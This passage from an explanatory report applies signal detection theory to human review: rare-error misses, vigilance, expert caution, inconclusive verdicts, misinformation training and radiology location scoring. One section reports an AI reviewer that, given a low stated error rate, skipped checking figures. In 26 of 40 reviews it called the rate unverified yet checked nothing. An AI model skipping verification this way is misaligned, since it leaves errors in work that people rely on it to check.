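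A follow-up study, *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022), tested just over 100 trainees and a similar number of novices, all with feedback. If a pair of prints from two different people counts as a flawed case, calling it a match is a miss. The miss rate was 45% when half the pairs were flawed and 70% when a tenth were. The false alarm rate fell from 29% to 13%, and the criterion c rose from 0.24 to 0.90. Sensitivity did not change significantly, and training did not protect against the effect.

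Whether that shift was a mistake depends on how bad each kind of error is. Participants were told to be quick and accurate, which suggests that both kinds mattered equally. Their average rates imply a d′ of only about 0.7. With that ability and a tenth of pairs flawed, the formula gives a best c above 3, so they should have called practically every pair a match. By that standard, they moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. But if wrongly declaring a match were ten times as bad as wrongly declaring a mismatch, the best c would be slightly below zero, and their c of 0.90 would be far too high. The low-prevalence effect is therefore harmful when misses do serious damage and people don't adjust for it.

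The best evidence from a real workplace comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in daily practice and a much smaller share in the single session. Prevalence probably explains much of the gap, but the session also differed in other ways. For example, people may read more carefully when they know they are in a study.

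How often each type of target appears may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. In a mobile game about airport screening, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation doesn't explain the whole difference. The result suggests that reviewing a document full of small slips might not prepare someone to spot its one fabricated result.

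Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes people who labelled images one at a time, with several judgements then combined for each image. Combining usually reduced errors. But in one study, individuals missed more than half the targets at 10% prevalence, and the crowd missed even more. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote of seven misses 71%. Majority voting assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and rare errors can break that assumption. (A rule that two votes out of seven are enough for a flag would catch more, at the price of more false alarms.)

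Some studies find no effect of low prevalence. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy to produce one.

### Caution, lost ability or giving up early?

Most of the change appears to be in the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. The criterion was on average 1.80 standard deviations more conservative at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These are standard deviations of the differences between people or conditions, so 1.80 isn't a change in c. The corresponding difference in sensitivity was 0.13, with an interval that included zero (−0.11 to 0.37).

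The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that researchers published striking results more readily. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their inclusion criteria.

A third explanation is that people stop looking sooner, because a long search seems like a waste of time when nearly every bag is safe. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people took less time to answer "no target" as targets became rarer, while their d′ stayed the same. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence affects both the usual criterion, which people apply to each item they look at, and a quitting threshold, which determines how long they search before giving up. *Using Eye Movements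 to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this with eye-tracking, reporting that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

Early quitting is easy to mistake for the other two explanations. If the balanced reviewer from earlier, with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, starts passing half of all cases unread, both rates halve, to 0.42 and 0.08. Their d′ falls from 2 to 1.2 and their c rises from 0 to 0.8, as if they had become both less able and more cautious, though they judge the cases they read as before. Since d′ hardly falls in the combined studies, skipping on that scale can't be the main cause of the effect there, but a little skipping could still go unnoticed.

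Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the quitting explanation for searches of moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

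Attempts to fix the effect also suggest that it comes from the criterion. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback raised detection. But they also raised false alarms, as one would expect if people had simply become more willing to say yes.

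Feedback can also be unhelpful. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the result after every trial. Most of that feedback confirms that passing the case was right. Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous items into categories can shift the opposite way. As threatening faces or unethical research proposals become rarer, people start to count milder examples as threatening or unethical.

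Most people who review documents and code don't find out promptly whether each judgement was right. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how many rare errors these reviewers would miss. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a serious error might instead start treating trivial faults as serious. Hardly any of this research uses long documents, so we can't tell from it which tendency is stronger there.

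### Long sessions

People also detect fewer signals as a session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study in 1948, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to ask whether people lose sensitivity, become more reluctant to report a signal, or both.

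*Beyond detection rate* points out that false alarms are often too rare to show whether a reviewer who catches fewer errors has become more reluctant to object or less able to detect errors. Imagine a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and flags 0.5% of clean cases in the first hour, but catches only 60% of errors in the fourth. If they have become more reluctant and their d′ is unchanged, their false alarm rate should fall to about 0.08%. If their ability has declined but they still require the same amount of evidence, it should stay at 0.5%. In 200 clean cases, we would expect an average of 0.2 false alarms under the first explanation and one under the second, so a single session can't distinguish them.

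*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline in detection over a session is a strategic change in response bias, driven by motivation and effort, rather than a real loss of perception. The low-prevalence effect makes this plausible, because signals in vigilance tasks are rare. Someone who starts out expecting more of them will learn to say yes less often as the session goes on, even if they aren't tired.

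Mackworth's observers couldn't look again at a brief target they had missed, whereas a reviewer can reread a paragraph or take a break, so a reviewer's performance might decline less. But a tired reviewer who sets their own pace can also skim.

### Deciding whether to check at all

The formula for the best criterion leaves out the effort of gathering evidence. It assumes the reviewer already has an impression of the case and only has to decide whether to object. In practice, reviewers also choose how much evidence to collect, and when errors are rare, that choice may matter more than the criterion.

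In the earlier example, at 5% prevalence, reviewing 1,000 cases reduces the combined harm of misses and false alarms from the equivalent of 500 false alarms to 300, or by 0.2 per case. If a false alarm wastes 30 minutes, the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than six minutes per case. At 1% prevalence, with everything else the same, the review would have to take less than about 20 seconds per case.

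Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, and κ the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so the early minutes are the most productive. Finding the error saves D − R minutes, where D is what it would cost later and R is the time needed to fix it now. The expected saving from one more minute of checking is therefore

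(q/κ) × e^(−V/κ) × (D − R)

The reviewer should stop when this falls to one minute, which happens at

**V = κ × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(D − R)**

If the error rate is below a threshold, q₀, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with later if missed, so q₀ is about 0.85%. If a draft has a 10% chance of error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking it.

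Under this rule, the share of drafts that go out with an error is always q₀, as long as checking is worthwhile. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves time, but the final work contains just as many errors because the reviewer checks the better drafts less. People also stop searching early when targets are rare, and by the same reasoning this can be a sensible use of their time.

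Trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. One who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the true rate is well above q₀, and they depend on the assumed search curve. Lijo shows that, whatever the curve's shape, too much trust either reduces checking and increases missed errors or changes neither.

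The model assumes that reviewers never raise a false alarm. Signal detection theory includes false alarms but takes the amount of evidence as given. Real reviewers do raise false alarms, and the amount of evidence they have varies.

Lijo tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not on people. The model checked briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and some briefs had one planted error. The instructions counted each lookup of a figure as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile above an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. This threshold depends on the values in the instructions, so it isn't a general rule for reviewers.

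When told the true error rate, the AI checked either every figure or none in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of reviews, and at 10% or more it did so in all of them. This pattern is close to the arithmetic in the instructions, so it shows that the model followed them. It doesn't show that people would make the same trade-off, and Lijo notes that the experiment also provides no evidence about the low-prevalence effect in human search.

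In another part of the experiment, 12 of 40 briefs contained an error. When the AI knew that the rate was 30%, it caught all 12. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and caught only 3 errors. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Yet whenever it looked up a figure that exposed an error, it corrected the error. The AI missed errors because it hadn't looked for them, though someone who saw only the final verdicts might have blamed poor ability or excessive caution.

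## Are expert reviewers better at spotting errors, or only more careful about what they flag?

Experts can be both better than novices at spotting errors and more careful about what they flag. Qualified fingerprint examiners, for example, are much better than novices at telling whether two prints came from the same finger, and they also require more evidence before they declare a match. A study that counts only one kind of correct answer can exaggerate the difference in skill, hide it or even make it appear reversed.

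Imagine that experts and novices review the same mixture of flawed and clean reports, with these invented results:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| d′ | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The novices catch more of the flawed reports, but they also flag 40% of the clean ones, eight times the experts' rate. The experts are much better at telling flawed reports from clean ones, and they flag less readily. If the simplest version of the theory holds, experts who relaxed their criterion until they flagged 40% of clean reports would catch 98% of the flawed ones, while novices who tightened theirs until they flagged only 5% of clean reports would catch 36%.

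The hit rate equals Φ(d′/2 − c), so ranking reviewers by how many errors they catch means ranking them by d′/2 − c. The more able group will therefore catch fewer errors whenever its c is higher by more than half its advantage in d′. In this example, the experts' c is about 0.9 higher, and half their advantage in d′ is about 0.5.

### Fingerprint examiners

Researchers matched 44 qualified fingerprint examiners with 44 novices of similar age, gender and education. Each examiner and their matched novice judged the same 24 pairs of prints from real case files, so neither group had easier prints. The researchers had picked pairs that were very hard to tell apart, and half the pairs came from the same finger. Participants rated each pair from 1 (sure different) to 12 (sure same), where 7 or more counted as "same", and received no feedback.

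| | Examiners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs judged "same" | 77% | 70% |
| Non-matching pairs judged "different" | 88% | 48% |
| Percent correct | 83 | 59 |
| d′ | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| c, if a match is the signal | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| c, if a mismatch is the signal | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The examiners' advantage is 7 percentage points on matching pairs and 40 points on non-matching pairs.

The signal in this experiment is a match. If we instead treat a mismatch as the error to be flagged, as we did for the fingerprint trainees in the previous section, the examiners flag 88% of mismatches and 23% of matches, and the novices flag 48% and 30%. This doesn't change d′, but it reverses the sign of c. Examiners who are cautious about declaring a match are also quick to object to one, so calling an expert "careful" is only informative if we say which mistake they are careful to avoid.

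The examiners' caution makes sense if a false match, which can help convict an innocent person, does more harm than a missed one. But firearms examiners seem more willing to declare a match.

The results don't measure error rates in police work, because the pairs were unusually hard and the examiners worked under time pressure without their normal tools.

Much of the examiners' advantage comes from prints that look alike but don't match. Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, used a police database to find these look-alikes. In one experiment, they added so much visual noise to the prints that three examiners said too little detail remained for an identification. Thirteen other examiners still judged 87% of the pairs correctly, compared with 72% for 30 novices. The examiners did as well on look-alikes as on true matches, while the novices did far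 worse on look-alikes. The examiners' advantage was also clearest on look-alikes when pairs were shown for 2 seconds and when they were shown for 60.

If reviewers of documents and code are similar, a test full of obvious errors and ordinary correct work would understate what experts can do. To measure their ability, the test would need to include plausible errors and correct work that looks wrong.

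### When the choice of measure matters

The researchers who tested the 44 examiners also ran simulations to see how a study's design affects the measured gap. They drew new ratings for 44 examiners and 44 novices from distributions based on the real results, changed one feature at a time, and repeated each version 100 times.

The researchers changed the examiners' response bias by moving all their average ratings up or down in half-point steps. The examiners stayed well ahead on every measure, and the size of their lead barely changed. Percent correct slightly understated the lead when the bias was strong, and the AUC rose a little as the examiners became more reluctant to say "same".

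That is reassuring about this experiment, but it doesn't show that bias is harmless in general. The two groups differed so much in ability that only an enormous bias could have made their scores equal. With a d′ of 1.9, the examiners' c would have to be nearly 1.9 standard deviations from neutral for their percent correct to fall to the novices' 59, and they would then find fewer than one in five of the matches. The researchers also warn that the bias shifts in their experiment may have been too mild to affect the results much.

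Suppose instead that experts have a d′ of 1.5 and unbiased novices have a d′ of 1.2. The experts would lose their lead in percent correct if their c were about 0.7. If the researchers counted only the errors caught, a c of 0.15 would be enough to erase the lead.

Next, the researchers changed the mix of cases. This had a large effect on percent correct and little on d′, A′ or the AUC, though those became less stable when one kind of pair was scarce. The reason is easy to see from the real rates. If 21 of the 24 pairs match, the examiners should get 78% right and the novices 67%. If only 3 match, the figures are 87% and 51%. The gap more than triples because the second mix consists mainly of the pairs on which novices do badly. (This assumes that people's rates stay the same when the mix changes, which the low-prevalence effect makes doubtful.)

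The third simulation made the task easier by moving the average ratings towards the correct ends of the scale, until both groups scored almost perfectly and no measure showed a difference between them. This has happened with real tests. Professional examiners did extremely well on a set of commercial proficiency tests, but people with no formal experience later got many of the same items right. A high score is therefore weak evidence of expertise unless novices have taken the same test and done worse. A test that is too hard also fails to separate the groups, because everyone scores near chance.

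So confusing ability with caution does little harm when the gap in ability is large, the test has equal numbers of flawed and clean cases, and the study counts both kinds of mistake. You can also check without a formula whether one group did better on both kinds of case. The examiners did better than the novices on both matching and non-matching pairs, which a difference in criterion can't produce, because moving the criterion always improves one rate and worsens the other. The confusion becomes serious when one group is better on one kind of case and worse on the other.

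### Same ability, different caution

Thompson and Tangen's memory experiments are an example with real experts. In one, 16 examiners and 42 novices saw a fingerprint for five seconds, waited five seconds, and then judged whether a second print came from the same finger. In the other, nearly all the same people studied 50 prints, did word puzzles for five minutes, and then said whether they had seen each print in a new series before. The "old" prints in that series were different impressions of the studied fingers. The d′ values below come from each group's average rates.

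| | Examiners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| **After five seconds** | | |
| Same finger, judged "same" | 54% | 62% |
| Different finger, judged "different" | 82% | 46% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **After five minutes** | | |
| Old print, judged "old" | 33% | 52% |
| New print, judged "new" | 75% | 52% |
| d′ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

After five seconds, the novices correctly identified slightly more of the matches than the examiners did, as in the invented example at the start of this section. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. But a study that used only matching pairs would have found no sign of expertise, even though the examiners were clearly better at the task overall.

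After five minutes, the examiners and novices remembered the prints about equally well. The examiners were right 54% of the time and the novices 52%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the examiners said "new" most of the time, whether or not they had seen the print before, and much more often than the novices did. Their memories would therefore have seemed much better than the novices' if the test had contained only new prints, and much worse if it had contained only old ones.

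The two groups may still differ in how well they remember prints, because the experiment had only 16 examiners and differences in ability are hard to detect when everyone is close to guessing. Corbett, Tangen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, later found that examiners remember prints substantially better than novices over short intervals. The five-minute experiment is still a good warning, because the examiners' professional caution carried over to a task in which they had almost no advantage in ability.

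### Reviewers who "cannot tell"

Many experts can give a third answer. Fingerprint, handwriting and firearms examiners can call the evidence inconclusive, and a reviewer of code or manuscripts can say they're unable to judge. This makes experts and novices harder to compare, because they may use the third answer at different rates.

In 2010 Bird and colleagues asked professional handwriting examiners and novices to tell genuine handwriting from disguised handwriting. The professionals were right on 73% of trials, wrong on 4% and inconclusive on 23%. The novices were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and inconclusive on 8%. Who did better depends on what one does with the inconclusive answers:

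| Scoring of "inconclusive" | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 73% | 80% |
| Leave it out | 95% | 87% |
| Count it as half right | 84.5% | 84% |

Novices win under the first rule, professionals win under the second, and the third gives almost a tie.

Bird and colleagues concluded that part of handwriting expertise is knowing when there is enough information to decide. They may be right, but these figures can't establish it, because how often people say "inconclusive" depends partly on how willing they are to say it, as with "flawed". A researcher could probably make the novices look more like the professionals just by telling them to give a definite answer only when they were very sure.

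Leaving out the inconclusive answers is tempting, because d′ needs two kinds of verdict, but it flatters people who avoid hard cases. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias. Suppose they say "cannot tell" whenever the evidence lies within half a standard deviation of their criterion, which happens in about 30% of cases. Signal detection theory gives these results for equal numbers of flawed and clean cases:

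| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has to decide | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Leave those cases out | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Count each as half a flag | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Count each as a pass | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. Leaving out the uncertain cases raises d′ by more than a third, because the reviewer would have got those wrong most often. Counting each as half a flag lowers d′, because it treats weak but useful impressions as random guesses. In simulations with the fingerprint ratings, as examiners used "inconclusive" for a wider range of ratings, they likewise seemed to improve when those cases were left out and to fall towards the novices' level when each counted as half a flag.

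Counting every "cannot tell" as a pass gives the right d′ here, since the reviewer then behaves like someone with a stricter criterion. It's also the realistic choice if uncertain reviewers let work through. But it measures ability correctly only if "cannot tell" always means that the evidence was middling. A reviewer might say it for reasons unrelated to how suspicious the work looked, such as a missing data file or statistics they don't understand.

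A better solution is to ask two questions. Reviewers first say whether the case is flawed or clean, or rate it, even if they're guessing. They then say whether they had enough information to reach a verdict. The first answers cover every case, so researchers can calculate d′ or the AUC even when reviewers would have abstained. The second answers show how often reviewers would abstain in practice, and on which cases. Together, the answers also show how much more reliable verdicts become when reviewers can abstain. In the fingerprint experiment, treating ratings of 6 and 7 as inconclusive made the remaining verdicts more reliable but also discarded some correct ones. Of the pairs with those ratings, 47% matched, which is close to the half one would expect if the ratings carried no information.

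### Does training improve ability or increase suspicion?

The *BMJ* reviewers' modest improvement after training could have come from better detection or a greater readiness to object. The same question has caused much debate about *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two free online games meant to help people recognise misinformation. Players take the role of a fake-news spreader and try to win an audience with tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. The designers compare this to a vaccine, since a weak dose of manipulation should help people resist the real thing. In early studies, people rated headlines before and after playing. They trusted fake headlines less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that players had become better at spotting them.

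Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these papers with ROC curves in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They treat true news as the signal, so they use "more conservative" to mean readier to call a headline fake. In this report, a fake headline is the signal, so the same change is a greater readiness to flag.

In one experiment, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among 96 people who played *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 among 102 people who played Tetris. Neither change was significant, but the *Bad News* players became much more inclined to call both real and fake headlines fake. In another experiment, the AUC of 58 players stayed at 0.88, but they became much more inclined to flag headlines.

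When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham combined the results, players' AUC had improved by 0.08 standard deviations more than that of the control groups (p = 0.61), and their readiness to flag had increased by 0.41 standard deviations more (p = 0.012). The increase in flagging is fairly convincing. The evidence for little or no improvement in AUC is weaker than the paper's title implies. The reported statistics give a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a modest improvement remains possible.

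Some of the early studies seemed to show better detection because they ignored true headlines or included very few. Others reported that trust in fake headlines fell more than trust in true ones, but a change in criterion can produce that pattern without any improvement in detection. For example, if the cautious reviewer from the second section relaxes their criterion to match the balanced reviewer's, their hit rate rises by 34 percentage points and their false alarm rate by only 14, but their d′ doesn't improve. Higham recommends the AUC because differences between average ratings depend on where people place their criteria.

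The largest early study, with 13,564 players, found that AUC rose from 0.88 before the game to 0.91 after it. However, its true headlines came from well-known news events, and players rated them as reliable even before playing. A general rise in suspicion would have little effect on the ratings of headlines that people already knew to be true.

Someone who flags more readily hasn't necessarily lowered their standard of proof. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that the same data would result if all headlines, true and fake, looked less believable after the game. The formula for c can't separate these two explanations, because it measures the criterion relative to the evidence. The difference could matter in practice, because someone who has lowered their standard can raise it again when asked, while someone who now finds everything dubious may not realise that anything has changed.

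Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, had four teams of students repeat one of the early studies with more true posts, 8 alongside 24 false ones. About half of the 353 participants played *Bad News* and half played Tetris. Among *Bad News* players, trust in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations, much as in the original study, but trust in true posts also fell, by 0.51. The game had no detectable effect on the AUC. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on the AUC than if it had one.

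An experiment in India had seemed to show a clear benefit from playing the Bad News game, with AUC rising by 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 people. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. They found no significant change in either discrimination or bias. However, each set had only two true headlines, so the experiment gives only a rough measure of how often people wrongly reject true ones.

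Supporters of the games replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They reanalysed 33 experiments, some of which used videos instead of games, with 37,025 participants in total. They found that training improved discrimination and did not make people more suspicious in general.

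The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments come from the supporters' own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are easier to recognise than real misinformation, running more of them won't fix it. The same caution applies to the other side, since two of the three people who wrote the Indian replication also wrote the original critique. Graham and colleagues' study is more independent, but it tested only Canadian students and one game. I think the games probably make many players more suspicious, and that any improvement in their ability to tell real news from fake is small.

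Feedback may help. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues combined the game *Bad News* with exercises that told people whether their judgements were right. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of an experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played the game became readier to flag headlines by 0.35 standard deviations but no better at telling true from fake. With feedback, readiness rose by 0.16 and discrimination improved by a barely detectable 0.06.

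### Training intelligence analysts

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report a clearer gain. They tested 32 US government analysts on photographs and AI-generated pictures. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online lesson, and then judged 40 more. The lesson covered signs of AI generation such as malformed hands, waxy skin and inconsistent shadows, and warned against relying on any single clue. Half the analysts saw image set A first, and the rest saw set B first.

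After the lesson, d′ was 0.36 higher (p = 0.003). The criterion c was 0.12 lower, a slight shift towards calling images AI-generated, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). The signal in this study is an AI-generated image, so the results need no conversion.

Kamali and colleagues also say that the improvement came mainly from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 percentage points. That figure appears to be a mistake. It comes from a regression coefficient that adds up accuracy on set A before and after the lesson and subtracts accuracy on set B before and after. If the lesson helped equally with both sets, its effect would cancel out completely. The coefficient mostly shows that set A was easier. Adding up the coefficients in the right combinations gives the rates for the same images before and after the lesson:

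| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Set A: AI-generated images flagged | 78% | 87% |
| Set A: real images flagged | 33% | 29% |
| Set B: AI-generated images flagged | 77% | 84% |
| Set B: real images flagged | 39% | 37% |

On average, the hit rate rose by about 8 points and the false alarm rate fell by about 3. Overall accuracy rose by between 5 and 6 points, not the 9 that Kamali and colleagues report. The changes in d′ and c average over both orders, so they don't have this problem, and they agree well with the corrected rates.

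The lesson therefore seems to have improved the analysts' ability, since both kinds of mistake became rarer. It may have made them more suspicious as well. A p-value of 0.23 with 32 people leaves room for a change in c anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.1. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that around 40% of the rise in catches, measured in standard deviations, came from a lower criterion. (The hit rate depends on d′/2 − c, which rose by 0.18 because of d′ and by 0.12 because of c.)

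The study also had no group that judged both sets without a lesson, so practice could explain part of the gain. Five of the test images had appeared in the lesson. Kamali and colleagues checked whether these affected the result, but they used the same faulty coefficient. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it's unclear how long the improvement lasts.

Kamali and colleagues describe a study in which training raised the share of AI-generated faces that people identified by nearly 20 percentage points, but also raised the share of real faces they rejected by 5 points. We can't tell from those two changes alone whether ability improved. If the hit rate went from 50% to 70% and the false alarm rate from 20% to 25%, d′ rose from 0.8 to 1.2. If the false alarm rate instead went from 2% to 7%, with the same hit rates, d′ stayed at about 2.0 and people had only become more willing to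 flag faces. Any report on training should therefore give the rates before and after, not just the changes. In another study they cite, a written checklist without examples or feedback produced no significant improvement.

Analysts who had done digital forensics before also did better. Before the lesson, they were right about 74% of the time and flagged around 30% of real images, while those with no experience were right about 63% of the time and flagged 44%. These figures imply that the experienced analysts also caught more of the AI-generated images, so caution alone can't explain their advantage. Among the experienced analysts, though, those with more than a year's experience did no better than those with less, and they improved the least after the lesson, by 2 points compared with 9 for the beginners. Each group had only about ten people, so the differences in improvement could easily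 be due to chance.

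## How do radiologists' methods score a reader who must also say where the problem is?

Under radiologists' methods, a reader gets credit for finding a tumour only if they mark a spot close enough to it. The best score from these methods is the area under the weighted AFROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a reader rates a real tumour as more suspicious than anything they mark on a healthy patient's image.

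The measures described so far score each case as a whole, so a reader can get credit for a lucky mistake. Suppose a mammogram shows a small tumour on one side and a harmless patch of dense tissue on the other. A reader overlooks the tumour, takes the patch for cancer and recalls the patient. Whole-case scoring counts this as a hit, as if the reader had seen the tumour.

Dev Chakraborty, a physicist who developed many of the alternatives, argues in *The FROC paradigm and visual search* that less expert readers get most of these lucky hits, which makes experts and non-experts look more alike than they are. Whole-case scoring is fine for a disease that spreads through both lungs, because there is no single place to point to.

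*Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of score for 335 Australian radiologists. Each test set had 60 mammogram cases, 20 of them with cancer, and the readers marked the location of any cancer they suspected. In one group, readers flagged 74.5% of the cancer cases but located 63.5% of the lesions (real abnormalities, not suspected ones). The lesion score was lower than the case score in every group. Flagging a cancer case but marking the wrong place explains only part of the gap, because a reader who finds one of two lesions in a case gets full credit for the case but half credit for the lesions.

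### Three ways to ask for a location

Chakraborty compares the methods using a mammogram with two lesions. The reader notices one lesion and two harmless spots that look suspicious, and never notices the other lesion. Here is what the reader might record under each method:

| Method | What the reader records |
|---|---|
| Whole case (ordinary ROC) | A rating of 5 for the image |
| LROC | A rating of 5 for the image, and one mark on the most suspicious spot |
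| Region of interest | A rating for each of four regions, such as 5, 3, 1 and 1 |
| Free response | A mark rated 4 on the lesion, and a mark rated 1 on a harmless spot |

In location ROC (LROC) analysis, the reader rates the whole case and marks the single most suspicious place, even if nothing looks wrong. The LROC curve plots the share of diseased cases that the reader both flags and locates correctly against the false alarm rate on clean cases. A reader who flags a diseased case but marks the wrong place therefore gets no credit. However, a reader who finds both lesions in the example scores no better than one who finds only the more obvious one.

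In the region-of-interest method, researchers divide each case into regions and the reader rates every region. The regions can be anatomical, such as the top of a lung, so nobody needs to draw lines on the image. Researchers then treat each region as a small case, either flawed or clean, and apply the ordinary measures. A reader can still get credit for a flawed region by reacting to the wrong spot in it, and large regions make this more likely. Carpentier and colleagues (2017) warn of a similar problem in studies of agreement between readers, where two readers who point to different spots in one region seem to agree. They say regions must be small and numerous, and cite a study that used 68 per patient.

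The free-response method lets readers mark as many places as they like and rate each mark. It comes from a 1961 hearing experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they heard a faint tone, without knowing how many tones there would be. Readers leave a case unmarked if it looks clean, so the lowest rating should mean "just possibly a lesion". Some researchers use the lowest rating to mean "nothing here", which Chakraborty says wastes a level of the scale.

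Philip Bunch and colleagues brought the method to radiology in the 1970s, as Chakraborty recounts in *The FROC paradigm*. They drilled 10 to 20 tiny holes at random places in each of several Teflon sheets, then X-rayed the sheets through a block of plastic to make the holes hard to see. They adjusted the X-rays until readers could find about half the holes. They told readers only that each sheet had between 0 and 30 holes, and the readers used a transparent overlay to mark and rate the ones they saw.

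### When is a mark close enough?

Before researchers can score a mark, they have to decide whether it refers to a lesion. Bunch's team accepted marks within about 1 mm of a hole. For round lesions, Chakraborty suggests accepting marks within one lesion diameter of the lesion's centre, so a mark for a 10 mm lesion can be up to 10 mm away. He advises against applying any such rule rigidly, because what matters is whether the mark would lead another doctor to the right place. He would have a radiologist outside the study judge doubtful marks.

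*MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, which tests software that looks for brain lesions, uses a stricter rule and accepts a detection only if the centre of the detected area lies inside the lesion. A mark 8 mm from the centre of a 10 mm lesion would count as a miss and a false mark under this rule, but as a correct find under the coin rule.

A rule that accepts marks farther from the target also rewards guessing. On one of Bunch's 5 cm square sheets with 15 holes, a random mark has about a 2% chance of being right if it has to be within 1 mm of a hole, and around a one in three chance if 5 mm is close enough.

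One mark may lie near two lesions, or two marks near one, so *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) treats matching marks to lesions as two decisions. Researchers need a criterion for whether a mark and a lesion are close enough, such as the distance between their centres or how much they overlap. They also need a rule for which mark belongs to which lesion when several pairs qualify. If a reader marks the same lesion twice, Chakraborty keeps the higher rating and ignores the other mark rather than counting it as false, because either mark would have led doctors to the lesion.

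In *Spatial localization accuracy of radiologists in free-response studies*, Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms propose avoiding a fixed cutoff by estimating the probability that each mark came from seeing a lesion. Their dataset was small, and they describe their results as preliminary.

### The FROC curve

Once every mark is either correct or false, researchers can draw the free-response ROC curve, or FROC curve. For each rating cutoff, it plots

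vertical axis = correctly located lesions / all lesions

horizontal axis = false marks / all cases

Imagine a reader who examines eight images, four with one lesion each and four clean. The reader rates marks from 1 to 4, with these invented results:

| Image | Rating of the lesion | Ratings of false marks |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased 1 | 4 | none |
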